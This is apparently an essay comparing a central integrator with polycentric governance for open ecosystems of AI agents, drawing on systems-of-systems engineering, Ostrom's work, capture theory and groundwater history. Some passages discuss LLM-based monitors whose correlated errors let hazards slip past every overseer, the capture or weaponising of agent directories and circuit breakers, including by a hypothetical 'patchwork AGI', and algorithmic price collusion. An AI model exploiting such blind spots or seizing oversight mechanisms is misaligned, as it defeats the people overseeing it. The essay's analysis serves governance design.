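# Central Integrator or Polycentric Governance for Open Ecosystems of AI Agents

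## Who assures a system of agents that nobody owns

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that repeatedly plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools and observes the result. Its owner is the organisation or person that deploys it and is responsible for it. Owners use agents to buy, book, negotiate and write code, and agents with different owners have begun to interact on shared infrastructure. An open agent ecosystem forms when agents with many owners interact on infrastructure that anyone may join and no single owner controls. Some of its dangers are system-level hazards, which arise from the interaction between agents and are not present in any single agent.

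People disagree about who should guard against those hazards. One proposal is a central integrator, a single designated body that is responsible for the behaviour of the whole system and has some power over its parts. The alternative is polycentric governance, in which several independent decision-making centres overlap, take account of one another and share some rules, but none commands the rest. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying such arrangements among people who share a resource such as water.

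### An order for surgical gloves

Suppose a chain of clinics runs a purchasing agent, a medical distributor runs a sales agent, and the two exchange orders through a messaging tool sold by a third company. The clinics' agent may request goods but needs a manager's approval to confirm a purchase. It requests 200 cartons of gloves and marks the request "authorised". In the clinics' software, that word means the agent has permission to start a purchase, but in the distributor's software it means somebody with a budget has approved one, so the sales agent ships the gloves at once.

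The messaging tool resends any order that both sides have not confirmed within ten minutes, and gives each resend a new reference number so that customers can trace every message. The sales agent rejects duplicates, but it recognises them by reference number, so it treats each resend as a new order. The manager is in a meeting for 45 minutes. By the time she opens the request, the tool has sent the order at minutes 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the distributor has dispatched 1,000 cartons that nobody at the clinics has approved.

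Every owner had tested its own part. The clinics had checked that their agent never confirms a purchase without approval, and it never did. The distributor had checked that its agent ships authorised orders promptly and drops repeats. The tool's vendor had checked that no order goes missing. But the clinics' safeguard set off the resends, because their agent had to wait for a person's approval.

None of the three owners could have seen the failure from its own log. The clinics' log shows one request and a pause. The distributor's log shows five orders with different references, all authorised and on time. The vendor's log comes closest, since it shows one order and four resends, but it doesn't record what "authorised" means to either customer or that trucks have left a warehouse. Someone would have to compare all three logs, and no owner has a right to see the others' logs.

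The glove example is invented, but its elements come from a framework that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote for the Australian government. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes "semantic divergence", in which a field such as "authorised" or "deadline" means different things to two companies even when both use the same message format. It adds that each organisation's logs and monitoring stop at its own boundary, and that no organisation can reverse a commitment alone once the commitment has crossed to another. The clinics can recover their position only through cooperation, contract or the courts, all of which work at human speed. Reid and colleagues also cite a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from miscoordination. They give that figure when discussing agents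 under a single organisation, and they expect the problem to worsen across boundaries.

### Testing the parts and assuring the whole

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably. Reid and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for activities that check whether controls work as intended. The glove order would pass this narrower kind of check if each owner carried it out separately, because the approval step was a control and it worked as the clinics intended.

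The owners had evidence about the three parts but none about the combination. Reid and colleagues argue that failures of interaction cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, so governance has to address the system of interacting agents. A joint test of the two agents would have shown that they interpreted "authorised" differently, but it would have missed the repeat shipments, which occur only when the messaging tool is also involved.

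The number of joint tests also grows quickly as agents and tools are added. Among 100 agents and tools, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 groups of three. When a single agent is updated, 99 of those pairs and 4,851 of those groups have to be tested again.

Engineers who connect large existing systems met this difficulty long before language models. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in a standard online reference for systems engineers, gives mostly institutional reasons for it. There may be no budget to test the whole system and no one with the authority to order a test. Owners update their parts on their own schedules, to suit their own users. Even well-understood parts can behave unexpectedly together. Often the best available measure of how the whole system performs comes from operational data, or from modelling and simulation. For agents, this means that much of the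 assurance must happen after deployment, and that it depends on whether somebody can gather records across owners.

### What kind of system this is

Mark Maier, an engineer at The Aerospace Corporation, set out to say what separates a "system of systems" from a system that is merely large. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, rejected size, complexity and geographic spread as tests and proposed two criteria:

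- Operational independence: if somebody took the whole apart, the components could still do useful work for their own customers.
- Managerial independence: the components do in fact run separately. Their owners acquire them separately and keep them going for purposes of their own.

A missile fails both tests because its motor and sensor cannot operate independently. An air defence network of radars, missile batteries and command posts passes if the units can and do operate independently. The same network would fail the tests if one authority bought and ran everything and removed the redundancy that lets units work alone.

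An open agent ecosystem easily passes this test, because the clinics' agent can buy from other distributors and only the clinics decide when to update or withdraw it.

Maier then divided systems of systems into three classes by their form of central control: directed, collaborative and virtual. In 2008, engineers working on United States defence programmes added a fourth, "acknowledged", for systems in which somebody manages the whole but the owners of the parts keep their independence. According to SEBoK, all four are now in an international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 21841.

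| Class | Central management | Common purpose | What holds the parts to it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | Yes, with authority over the parts | Yes | Command; the parts can work alone but normally do not | Air defence under one command |
| Acknowledged | A designated manager with resources | Yes | Agreements with owners, who keep their own funding and aims | Defence programmes that combine existing systems |
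| Collaborative | A central body without coercive power | Yes, by agreement | Leading participants grant or refuse service | The Internet |
| Virtual | None | None | The advantages of compliance | The World Wide Web; national economies |

The difference between the Internet and the Web helps to classify systems of agents. In Maier's account, the Internet is collaborative. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes its standards and cannot enforce them, but the major service providers can refuse to carry traffic that breaks them. The Web runs on top of the Internet and is virtual, because sites choose whether to follow its standards and what to use it for.

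Open agent ecosystems have the same two layers. Groups of companies can agree on the protocols agents use to exchange messages, so that layer is collaborative. The glove order went wrong in the other layer, the agents' interactions, which is virtual because it has no common purpose and no manager.

Misclassifying a system causes practical problems. Maier observes that the designer of a directed system can, up to a point, require a part to act against its own advantage, but nobody should expect that in a collaborative system. Designers who overestimate their control rely on cooperation they do not get. If they mistake a virtual system for a collaborative one, new uses will surprise them, including illegal ones. A government or company that appoints an integrator for agents therefore makes the ecosystem a directed system only to the extent that owners obey. A system's class can also change.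 The Internet began as a directed project of the US Advanced Research Projects Agency and later became collaborative.

Maier also repeats an older engineering maxim that the greatest leverage and the greatest dangers are at the interfaces. In the glove order, the danger was in one status field and one reference number.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by a different measure, the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents. They distinguish three tiers.

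Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can impose any rules it likes. Trust is based on the agents' common origin. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents but accept a single framework, either negotiated among themselves or set by a mediating party such as a marketplace. Trust is based on that shared framework. Advertising exchanges already work this way, with automated bidders competing in auctions that clear in milliseconds, although those bidders are not yet built on language models.

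Open environments have no central governing body. Counterparties start from distrust and verify or contain each interaction, and common rules exist only where participants choose to adopt them. (Some risks there fall to no existing actor, a gap that Reid and colleagues set out for policymakers.)

Because this scheme takes a minimum, a single outsider is enough to lower the tier. A company may believe that its customer-service agent is under singular governance, but this stops being true when a customer uses their own agent to deal with it. The glove order belongs to the federated tier if all three companies trade on a marketplace whose terms bind them, and to the open tier otherwise.

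The software engineer Ian Sommerville had already recast Maier's classes along similar lines in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*. He separates governance, the decisions that set goals, policies and constraints, from management, which carries them out. He also distinguishes organisational systems, federated systems and looser "coalitions". His federations require a voluntary body on which every owner has a representative, while Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute also count a framework that a mediator writes alone. This difference matters a great deal for control. A distributor that clicks to accept a marketplace's standard terms has joined a federation by Reid and colleagues' definition, but not by Sommerville's.

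Most business agents have not reached the open tier. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and report that in mid-2026 firms rarely connected agents to one another by design, and that customer-facing agents usually had narrow tasks and strict limits. Consumers move faster because they can install an open-source agent such as OpenClaw without approval from a risk department. The consultations covered only a few industries and are a rough guide, but they suggest that governments and owners still have some time to choose an arrangement before most of the traffic arrives.

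### Kinds of authority, and what any arrangement must supply

"A designated authority" can mean a regulator, a platform or a registry. A regulator gets its power from law, so it can compel owners without their agreement, but its reach usually ends at a border. A platform is a company that runs the infrastructure on which agents meet. It governs by contract and code and can remove an agent within seconds, but only from its own infrastructure. A registry is a directory that lists agents, tools or identities and may set conditions for a listing. Removal from a registry matters only if other people refuse to deal with whatever is not listed.

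One body can be two of these at once, as when a platform keeps the registry for its own marketplace. Separating them is still useful because an argument for "central oversight" that holds for a regulator may fail for a registry.

Whoever does the governing, six functions have to come from somewhere.

| Function | What somebody must be able to do | In the glove order |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Tie each agent to an owner who answers for it | The distributor knows which company stands behind the request |
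| Admission | Decide which agents and tools may take part, and on what conditions | All three companies adopt one meaning of "authorised" before they trade |
| Monitoring | Observe interactions across owners | Somebody sees five shipments against one request |
| Halting | Stop an agent, or a chain of interactions, in time | Somebody suspends the order within the first ten minutes |
| Incident reporting | Collect accounts of failures and warn others at risk | The tool's other customers learn about the resends |
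| Redress | Settle who bears the loss and see that they pay | The companies divide the cost of returning 800 or 1,000 cartons |

Several of the others depend on identity. Without it, one party can pose as many to gain influence or a false reputation (a Sybil attack). Reid and colleagues point out that a record of past conduct also loses its value if an agent can return under a new name.

The three kinds of authority differ in how much of this list they can supply. A registry can supply identity and admission but has little means of halting anything. A platform can in principle supply all six, but only for activity on the platform itself. Regulators can force companies to report incidents and pay for damage, but a report about the gloves would reach them weeks after the ten minutes had passed.

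### Polycentric governance

The idea of polycentric government comes from a quarrel about American cities. Reformers in the mid-twentieth century looked at metropolitan areas with dozens of overlapping municipalities, counties and special districts and saw a disorder that only consolidation would cure. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, challenged the assumption that so many units of government must be a pathology. (The Ostrom here is Vincent, Elinor's husband and collaborator.)

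Their definition begins with many centres of decision that are formally independent of each other, which is also true of any fragmented city. *Polycentrism*, a page on a Tufts University site, reproduces the rest of the definition, which distinguishes a polycentric system from a fragmented one. The centres take each other into account when they compete, they enter into contracts and cooperative ventures, and they "have recourse to central mechanisms to resolve conflicts". They form a system to the extent that they behave coherently and predictably towards each other. Whether a given set of bodies meets that standard is an empirical question, and the political scientist Michael McGinnis stresses that nobody can presume an orderly outcome. By this definition the three independent companies in the glove order were fragmented, because their safeguards took no account of one another and no body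 was in place to hear a dispute.

Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, conceded that the 1961 article had seriously neglected the general system of rules within which the centres adjust to each other. Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, include those rules in their definition of polycentricity as many centres with limited and autonomous powers under an overarching set of rules.

Ostrom also drew the contrast with a monocentric system, in which a single office or decision structure holds an ultimate monopoly on legitimate coercion. He never claimed that polycentric systems always perform well. Efficiency depended on three conditions:

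- the units of government match the scale of the effects they deal with;
- the units develop cooperative arrangements for joint activities that benefit them all;
- some other arrangement exists for settling conflicts among them.

In the gloves case, two groups could meet the first condition. A trade association for medical supplies could settle the meaning of "authorised", and the messaging tool's customers could jointly audit its resends. Each group would match the scale of its own problem. But the hazard came from the two problems together, so neither group would find it unless they talked to each other.

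Federated and polycentric governance are often confused. Federated governance, as Reid and colleagues use the term, binds all participants to one agreed framework, often with one mediator in charge. Polycentric governance has several frameworks, and a participant may answer to more than one. This vocabulary is awkward because Ostrom held that American federalism, with its separate state and national governments, is polycentric.

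Polycentric governance also need not be voluntary. The centres in the 1961 article were public bodies, and many of them could tax and punish. A regulator can therefore be one centre in a polycentric arrangement, as long as it does not command the others. The choice between a central integrator and polycentric governance is about whether one body answers for the whole system, and either can involve law. Elinor Ostrom later derived a set of design principles from shared resources that their users had governed for a long time.

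### Capture and coverage

Capture is control of a governing body or its rules by a party the body should govern, or by the interests of whoever operates it. The classic source is Stigler (1971), *The theory of economic regulation*, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in it. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry that can steer the state's coercive power will often prefer control over entry to a cash subsidy, which newcomers would share. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago publication, explains that producers tend to win such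 contests because they are few and compact and can organise, while consumers are scattered and poorly informed.

Stigler's own evidence is more mixed than his thesis. He examined the weight limits that US states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where long rail hauls left the railroads with less to fear, but also where farmers owned many trucks and where the roads were good. The railroads influenced the rules, but so did other people. A ProMarket retrospective lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness and gives its most famous sentence as the main example.

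The point about entry applies directly to agents, since admission is one of the six functions and the operator of a registry or platform that controls it decides who may compete. The operator's own interests also matter, because it may enter its own agents in the market it governs. Reid and colleagues treat such a platform as just another participant. That simplification is reasonable for a study of how agents fail together, but it omits the platform's power to set the rules.

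Coverage is the share of agents, interactions and hazards that an arrangement reaches. Each needs to be counted separately. A marketplace that demands a verified identity from every agent on it covers all of its own agents but no self-hosted ones, which run on their owners' machines outside any commercial platform. It may cover every trade on its site but miss the traders' calls to tools hosted elsewhere. The identity check also would not have addressed the hazard in the glove order, because all three companies were who they claimed to be.

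## The arguments for a central integrator and for polycentric governance

Writers on AI agents seldom defend either arrangement in its pure form. They tend to list the functions an agent ecosystem needs and leave open who should perform them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* is typical. This September 2026 memo, which grew out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, sets out five areas for action: identify agents, evaluate how they behave with other agents, monitor them continuously, report incidents, and reward good conduct through liability, insurance and procurement. The foundation left the question of who should do each of these to a later seminar, *When AI Agents Meet*.

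The reasons these writers give nevertheless add up to two arguments, each with four steps.

### The argument for an integrator

1. Some hazards exist only in the interaction between agents.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts these hazards by the agents' incentives into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The glove order was a case of miscoordination. Collusion is harder to trace to a fault in any one part. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) cites economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by observing the market, without communicating.

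Owners could still remove some of these hazards by fixing one part at a time. For example, the distributor would have shipped 200 cartons instead of 1,000 if it had compared the contents of orders as well as their reference numbers. But that fix is obvious only to somebody who has already seen the three parts together. Price collusion can't be fixed this way, because each algorithm is doing what its owner wants.

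2. No owner can see or stop these hazards alone.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) observes that when many people and organisations control the agents, perhaps nobody has access to the state of the whole system. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* concludes that somebody therefore has to monitor groups of agents as well as individual ones, especially for diffuse incidents with no single point of failure.

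This alone does not favour an integrator, because a new body would know no more than the owners until it received their logs, and the three companies in the glove order could have pooled theirs by contract. But owners must sign contracts before they know whose agents will be involved in a failure, and the chain may include an agent whose owner none of them has met. A body with legal power can demand records after the failure from anyone in its jurisdiction, which helps with reporting and redress but not with halting.

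3. Some functions require power over parties who would not volunteer.

Safety checks use computing time and slow an agent down, so agents that run them may lose business to agents that skip them. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for. They concede that this is difficult, because it isn't always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance.

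Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) think industry could start to provide identity for agents, at least, without any new law or government body. In their scheme, which came out of a workshop in August 2026, an agent registers with a third-party registry and receives a pseudonymous identifier. Like a number plate, the identifier reveals little to a stranger, but the registry can trace it to a legally responsible person. A counterparty may ignore the identifier, check only that it exists, or ask for more information, such as what the agent's owner has authorised it to do.

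Optional checking works when the party who decides whether to check also bears the loss. If two agents make a deal that harms a third party, neither has a reason to check the other's identification, and an owner with bad intentions will not register. Hadfield and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that agents could be required to show identification before they open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. Somebody would have to impose that requirement on banks and laboratories that did not want it.

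In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues come closer than the other writers here to defending compulsory authority over agents. They want regulators to be able to punish bad actors and revoke credentials, and say the law might even forbid transactions with unregistered agents. Their reason is that a society needs a way to expel agents that break its rules. But they do not leave all governance to one body. They also propose identifiers that each agent or its owner controls without any central authority, and credentials that a marketplace or another agent can issue.

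4. Therefore one designated body must be responsible for the whole.

This last step does not follow, because the third premise shows only that somebody must hold certain compulsory powers, and different bodies can hold different ones. For example, a court can order compensation, a regulator can demand incident reports, and a market operator can suspend trading.

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes a design that combines central and polycentric elements. A central directory ties every agent to its owner's verified legal identity, and no agent may enter the market without being listed there. When risk indicators pass a threshold, automatic circuit breakers trigger responses that range from limiting how often one agent can act to pausing all non-essential activity. Tomašev and colleagues also want several independent bodies with authority to investigate and intervene, and "regulatory markets"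 in which licensed private auditors and insurers compete to certify compliance.

Defenders of a central integrator can reasonably reply that dividing the functions creates new boundaries, and that the glove order went wrong at boundaries. For example, removing a dangerous agent from a registry achieves little if nobody tells the company that can stop it.

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes a conflict between environmental treaties. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, so the protocol was promoting what other treaties were trying to reduce. Governments took decades to amend it, and no treaty body had a duty to defer to another when their rules conflicted.

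So somebody should be responsible for looking for gaps and conflicts between the bodies. That role requires access to records and a right to be heard, but not command over everyone else. This conclusion is therefore much weaker than the fourth step.

Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, argue that nobody would expect thousands of unregulated ships to organise safe shipping lanes by themselves. They want agents to have equivalents of navigation rules, collision protocols and the tracking system that shows a vessel's position, speed and ownership. The comparison supports compulsory common rules and visible identities but not a single authority, since the maritime law they cite consists of duties on states to cooperate bilaterally, regionally and internationally. Ships are also easier to register than agents. Hadfield and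 colleagues note that agents can split, multiply or merge, and that an identity system would have to work for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds as well as for one that lasts 20 years.

Any design built around one directory also has difficulty covering every agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* has agents trade inside a sandbox, an enclosed market with guarded connections to the outside, but an open agent ecosystem has no such boundary. Tomašev and colleagues themselves write that no single actor controls how porous the boundary around an agent economy is, and that changing it means solving a collective action problem. They expect a porous agent economy to emerge by accident unless somebody intervenes. In such an economy, a directory would cover only the agents whose owners saw an advantage in entering the market and any others the law could reach.

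### The argument for polycentric governance

1. The knowledge that good rules require is local.

The computer scientist Virgílio Almeida and the political scientists Fernando Filgueiras and Ricardo Fabrino Mendonça want to spread authority over agents across many independent centres. Their paper *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* (2026) recommends local experiments, with constant documentation and human supervision, because the problems are local. Its example is GovAI, a platform on which Australian public servants develop and test AI tools for their own work.

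The glove order shows the limits of this premise, since three companies that knew their own software still missed the hazard. Local knowledge was still necessary, though, because a central body would also have missed the hazard unless it had learned from both customers what "authorised" meant to them.

Almeida and colleagues also oppose the usual response to machine speed, which is to have more algorithms oversee the algorithms. They accept automated systems as one part of the mix but argue that people must continue to lead auditing. People can feasibly lead an audit after the event, but human oversight cannot be the only means of halting agents, since Almeida and colleagues also say that machines decide far faster than people can oversee them.

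2. If one body governs everyone, its errors and its capture reach everyone.

Cihon and colleagues call centralized governance brittle because it depends on a single institution. Lobbyists then have only one target, which may lower the cost of influence. Even the World Health Organization was open to undue corporate influence during the 2009 influenza pandemic. If many institutions shared the work, they would all have to fail at once for governance to fail as completely.

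However, having many bodies does not guarantee protection. Cihon and colleagues point out that a powerful actor can afford to send representatives to every forum, while smaller parties cannot. For example, a large agent developer could staff ten standards committees more easily than a consumer group could staff one.

Tomašev and colleagues want central enforcement, but they warn that too much centralisation invites capture, and that whoever captured the directory and the circuit breakers could disable them or use them as weapons. They think the captor could also be a "patchwork AGI", a hypothetical network of agents that together match human abilities across the board although no single member does. They call for solutions that keep the governors accountable and incorruptible, but this only restates the problem.

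3. Owners can watch one another, and they can leave an arrangement that serves them badly.

Harré (2025) offers some theory for the first half in *From Firms to Computation*. He treats Elinor Ostrom's design principles as ways to change the payoffs in a game so that cooperation becomes worthwhile, and applies them to companies that employ both people and AI agents. But a company already has authority over its own agents, so we can learn little from the model about agents with different owners.

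Owners can free-ride on a shared monitoring service. Suppose ten owners can join one. Each member pays 3 a year, and the records it contributes reduce every owner's expected losses by 1, including those of non-members. If all ten join, each gains 10 and pays 3, which leaves 7. An owner who quits pays nothing and still gains 9 from the other members' records. If every owner quits for this reason, the service closes and each ends with 0.

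Members can prevent this if they refuse to trade with outsiders. In the example, an owner no longer gains by quitting once the lost trade is worth more than 2 to that owner. Voluntary membership can therefore survive, but only if members can recognise outsiders, which again requires identity, and are willing to turn down their business. Voluntary membership also does nothing for people who suffer harm but own no agent, because they have no membership to withdraw.

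The little evidence on whether agent owners form such arrangements unprompted is discouraging. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) checked the ecosystem around OpenClaw, the open-source agent, against 64 institutional functions derived from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, and found at most 19% of them in place and no coordination among those. By Vincent Ostrom's standard, that is fragmentation rather than polycentric order. The finding calls for some caution because it is one author's reading of public documents, the ecosystem was only months old, and Parsons's list includes functions, such as kinship, that software agents may not need.

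4. Overlap gives redundancy, because one overseer can catch what another misses.

Three overseers who each miss one hazard in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if their misses are independent. If they always miss the same hazards, they will together miss one in ten, and the second and third overseers add nothing. Tomašev and colleagues likewise state that their own layers of defence are robust if the layers fail in largely uncorrelated ways.

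That condition is doubtful when the overseers are programs. Agents act too fast for people to follow, so monitors will often use language models, and three separate institutions can easily rent the same model.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Renting different models does less to prevent shared errors than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined language models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

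| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, if models guessed at random | Same wrong answer, observed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |

Nearly all pairs on Helm, and every pair on HuggingFace, agreed more often than they would have by guessing at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. On Helm, the regression that Kim and colleagues fitted predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. An institution that chooses the best available model as its monitor is therefore likely to choose one that errs in the same way as a neighbouring institution's monitor.

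In the first of two further tests that more closely resemble oversight, Kim and colleagues used one model to judge the others. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, most of all those from the same company or model family, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

The second was a simulation of hiring, in which up to 20 firms ranked real CVs and each interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Similar agreement among 20 overseers could let a hazard get past all of them. However, some of the rejected applicants may simply have been a poor fit for the job, in which case rejecting them was not an error.

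This difficulty affects the whole field. Its critics ask how much agreement is too much, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the answer depends on which models and questions the researcher includes and on what the researcher counts as independence. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their successes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of the questions. But if 60% of the questions are so easy that both models always succeed, and each model independently has a one-in-four chance of success on each of the rest, they would match on 85%, even though each still scores 70% and neither has influenced the other.

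Kim and colleagues partly avoid this objection by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. Difficulty alone does not explain why two models pick the same wrong option, but a tempting wrong option might. If some options are more tempting than others, models can easily agree more often than random guessing would predict.

The distinction matters less to an overseer than to a theorist, because if all the monitors miss the hard cases, the hazard gets through whatever the reason. But the reason affects the remedy. A more varied set of models would help if the monitors miss the same cases because of shared training, but not if those cases are hard for every monitor.

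The leaderboard models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and answering exam questions is very different from monitoring trades. A later study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), found a similar pattern in forecasting. It compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions whose outcomes were known. For each pair of models, the correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Some of the outcomes may have been in the training data, which would distort these correlations.

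Several overseers therefore provide less protection than their number suggests, and variety among them has to be deliberate. This does not favour a central integrator, which would have no diversity at all if it relied on one model. Owners have little reason to make their monitors diverse, since they can also free-ride on the diversity that others supply. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a theoretical result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan that a shared scoring method can look best to each decision-maker separately and still leave everyone worse off, because its failures coincide.

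People may add useful variety. Kim and colleagues cite work in which language models' responses to creative tasks were far more alike than people's. If the same is true of judgments about agents' conduct, Almeida and colleagues have a second reason to keep audits under human control.

### Lessons from international institutions

The older debate about international bodies provides historical evidence on both arguments. Cihon, Maas and Kemp had helped write a 2019 proposal for specialised, centralised AI agencies, so they did not start out hostile to the idea. They use six criteria in their review.

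| Criterion | Favours | Example from Cihon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | Centralisation | Environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of breaking World Trade Organization (WTO) rules |
| Efficiency and participation | Centralisation | Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements multiply the cost of meetings and reports |
| Slowness and brittleness | Decentralisation | The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force |
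| Breadth of membership against depth of commitment | Decentralisation | Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote |
| Forum shopping | Either | Rich states moved talks on intellectual property between bodies until they reached the WTO; campaigners left a stalled forum to win a ban on landmines |
| Policy coordination | Either | Many separate trade treaties merged into the WTO, but only after decades |

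Not all of this applies to agents. States can refuse to sign a treaty, but a company must obey its own country's regulators, so the trade-off between breadth and depth largely disappears within one country. It returns when agents trade across borders or when a registry depends on owners joining voluntarily. Slow negotiation probably matters more for agents than for the climate, because agents may change several times before negotiators agree on definitions.

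Cihon and colleagues found that forum shopping, the international version of an owner's freedom to leave, mostly serves the powerful. The United States led most of the successful cases. Leading AI companies joined an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) but did not seem to give United Nations meetings the same priority. This complicates the polycentric claim that exit disciplines bad governance, since the owners who can leave most easily may be the ones that most need oversight.

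Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommended first monitoring the existing bodies to see whether their rules conflict, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. They suggested that the OECD's AI observatory or a United Nations coordination board review the results regularly. Either would monitor the whole system without having authority over its parts, and this role is also the part of the fourth step in the argument for an integrator that held up. Six years later, Almeida and colleagues, who favour many centres, still described AI governance as a weak regime with no defined centre.

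## Groundwater in southern California: owners who appointed their own monitor

Los Angeles sits above several groundwater basins, deep beds of sand and gravel that store water and refill slowly with rain. In the first half of the twentieth century, cities, water companies, farms and factories pumped out more water than rain replaced, and seawater began to seep in near the coast. Elinor Ostrom attended the pumpers' meetings as a young researcher and later told their history in *Governing the Commons* (1990).

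Each pumper had good reason to keep pumping, because a neighbour could take whatever water it left in the ground, and California law strengthened that incentive. Landowners had a claim to the water under their land, and a company that pumped water for use elsewhere could take only the surplus. But a company that openly took more than the surplus for five years gained a right superior to the landowners'. Nobody knew how large the surplus was, so lawyers advised their clients to pump as much as they needed and defend themselves later.

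### The Raymond Basin lawsuit

Raymond Basin lies inland, and the city of Pasadena pumped as much from it as the other producers combined. Pasadena first tried to negotiate a voluntary cut and failed. In 1937 it sued the city of Alhambra and 30 other producers, and the court asked a state agency to measure the basin. The agency reported in 1943 that the producers were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year from a basin that could safely yield 21,900. (An acre-foot would cover an acre of land to a depth of one foot.)

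The lawsuit meant that if talks failed, a judge would decide whose rights came first, whereas before everyone would have gone on pumping. Nobody could predict how the judge would rule. Ostrom illustrates the choice with simplified figures in which landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet, companies and cities without land rights pump 18,000, and the total has to fall to 22,000.

| Outcome | Landowners keep | Others keep |
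|---|---|---|
| The judge puts the landowners first | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| The judge puts the others first | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| Everyone cuts by the same proportion | 8,800 | 13,200 |

A proportional cut spared each group its worst outcome. Within six months, all but two of the 32 parties had agreed to one, and one of those two signed later. The parties justified the cut with a new legal idea, "mutual prescription". The basin had no surplus, so each party had been taking water at the expense of all the others, and they could treat all their rights as equal. In December 1944 the judge made the agreement a judgment that also bound the one company that never signed. The company appealed to the California Supreme Court and lost.

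### West Basin and the owners who refused

West Basin, on the coast, had about 500 producers, none of them dominant. Those near the sea stood to lose their wells to salt water long before those inland, who could see the salt as a local problem. A federal survey in 1944 found no natural barrier that would stop the seawater. The main producers then formed the West Basin Water Association, a voluntary body that paid for technical studies and opened its files to every member. In October 1945 three producers went to court.

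The state agency that studied the basin for the court estimated its safe yield at 30,000 acre-feet a year. By 1952 the producers were pumping 90,000, so even those who favoured cuts opposed the agency's recommendation. A committee of lawyers and engineers from the association worked out that producers could give up 25% to 30% without serious economic harm. It drafted an interim agreement that based each producer's share on its pumping up to 1949. The agreement took effect only once the holders of 80% of those shares had signed, so nobody who signed early risked cutting back alone. By November 1954 the holders of 82.5% had signed.

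Two large producers had not signed. One of them, the California Water Service Company, had helped start the lawsuit and had held its pumping steady since 1944, so the 1949 baseline slightly reduced its share. It refused to sign but stayed within its allotment.

By 1960 the inland city of Hawthorne was pumping over 2,250 acre-feet a year more than its allotment. It saved at least $100,000 over the interim period while its neighbours' water levels fell. The association sent envoys and gave Hawthorne's mayor a seat on its executive committee, but the city did not cut back. The final judgment, in August 1961, also bound those who had refused to sign. Hawthorne appealed, lost, and reduced its pumping to the amount in the judgment.

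Producers in neighbouring Central Basin learned from this. They hired a private engineering firm to collect most of the data before they went to court in 1962, and reached an interim agreement within ten months.

| | Raymond | West | Central |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area (square miles) | 40 | 170 | 277 |
| Producers | 32 | About 500 | About 750 well owners |
| Lawsuit to final settlement | 1937–1944 | 1945–1961 | 1962–1965 |
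| Change in pumping (acre-feet a year) | From 29,400 to 21,900 | From 90,000 in 1952 to rights of 64,065 | A cut of 20%, or about 45,000 |
| Estimated legal costs | About $300,000 | $3 million | $450,000 |

### A monitor without the power to punish

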